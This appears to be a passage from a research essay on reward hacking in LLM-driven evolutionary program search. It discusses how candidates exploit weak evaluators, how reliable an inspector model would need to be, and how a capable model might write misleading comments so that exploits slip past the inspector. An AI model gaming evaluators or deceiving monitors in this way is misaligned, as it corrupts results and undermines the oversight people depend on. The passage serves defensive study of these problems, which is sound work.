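Hiding the evaluator's code is useful only if the model would otherwise target it. Google recommends keeping the scoring logic in a separate file that the model can't see, which does little harm when the task description is complete. For ordinary programming, read-only access to the tests is probably a better compromise, because hiding them reduced honest performance in ImpossibleBench. Hiding the evaluator is more attractive when it is known to be weak, for instance because it relies on a judging model.

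The evidence on limited feedback is mixed. The agents that Bertran and colleagues tested did just as well with one-bit feedback, but Lumer and colleagues got better prompts with detailed feedback. A developer who expects mostly accidents gains little by withholding feedback on a large test set, except that doing so removes the partial credit that helps a search assemble an exploit with several parts.

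Cutting the number of candidates helps mainly against rare accidents, and choosing a weaker model mainly against targeted exploits.

### An inspector is also an evaluator

Barring suspected exploits from becoming parents should help under either explanation, because it stops the search from building on them. Vesper offers the only direct test of this, and the results are disappointing. It reports that inspection improved the search with the stronger model, but once scores above 3 were excluded, inspection did not raise the best score. Without the trial history, the best score was 2.63599 with or without inspection. With the history, it was 2.63110 with inspection and 2.63599 without.

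The uninspected runs reached that score even though exploits could have become parents throughout the search, because the developers excluded impossible scores only when reporting results. This is evidence against the idea that one exploit with an inflated score makes the rest of a search useless. Vesper runs five separate islands, though, and an agent that works on a program for a long time may depend less on a good parent. The damage could be greater in a system like OpenEvolve, where each call only edits the parent.

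Inspection also left fewer tokens for the search. With the stronger model, candidates per run fell by about a quarter, from 452 to 338 without the history and from 742 to 568 with it. The weaker model did worse with inspection (2.627 instead of 2.636 without the history, 2.612 instead of 2.636 with it). Vesper's developers attribute this to the extra token use, but the weaker model's candidates fell by only 8 and 3 percent, so chance seems at least as likely an explanation.

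An inspector has to be extremely reliable to keep exploits out of a search. Vesper's inspector flagged about 26 exploits per run without the trial history. If it caught each one independently with a probability of 95 percent, at least one of 26 would get through 74 percent of the time. Since a search favours high scores, one may be enough to distort the result. To keep the risk of missing any below 5 percent, the inspector would have to catch 99.8 percent of them. Vesper's did stop every impossible score, but these are the easiest exploits to recognize. Its developers don't report how often its verdicts were right, so it may also have missed subtler exploits or barred honest programs.

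Assuming independence is also optimistic. If the inspector consistently overlooks one type of exploit, the search will keep that type and discard the others over time, through blind selection against this second evaluator. A capable inner model might speed this up by writing comments that make an exploit look legitimate, much as false descriptions misled the labeller in ACES.

Some precautions take little effort. The inspector can read the code with comments and explanations removed. Developers can keep its verdicts out of the prompts, so that the inner model doesn't learn what the inspector catches. The inspector should also be a different model from the one that wrote the code. Drexler argues that independent checks need diversity among AI systems, and in half of Vesper's inspected conditions the same model wrote and inspected the programs. It takes more work to have a person read a sample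 of the candidates that passed as well as those that failed, but only the ones that passed can show what the inspector misses.
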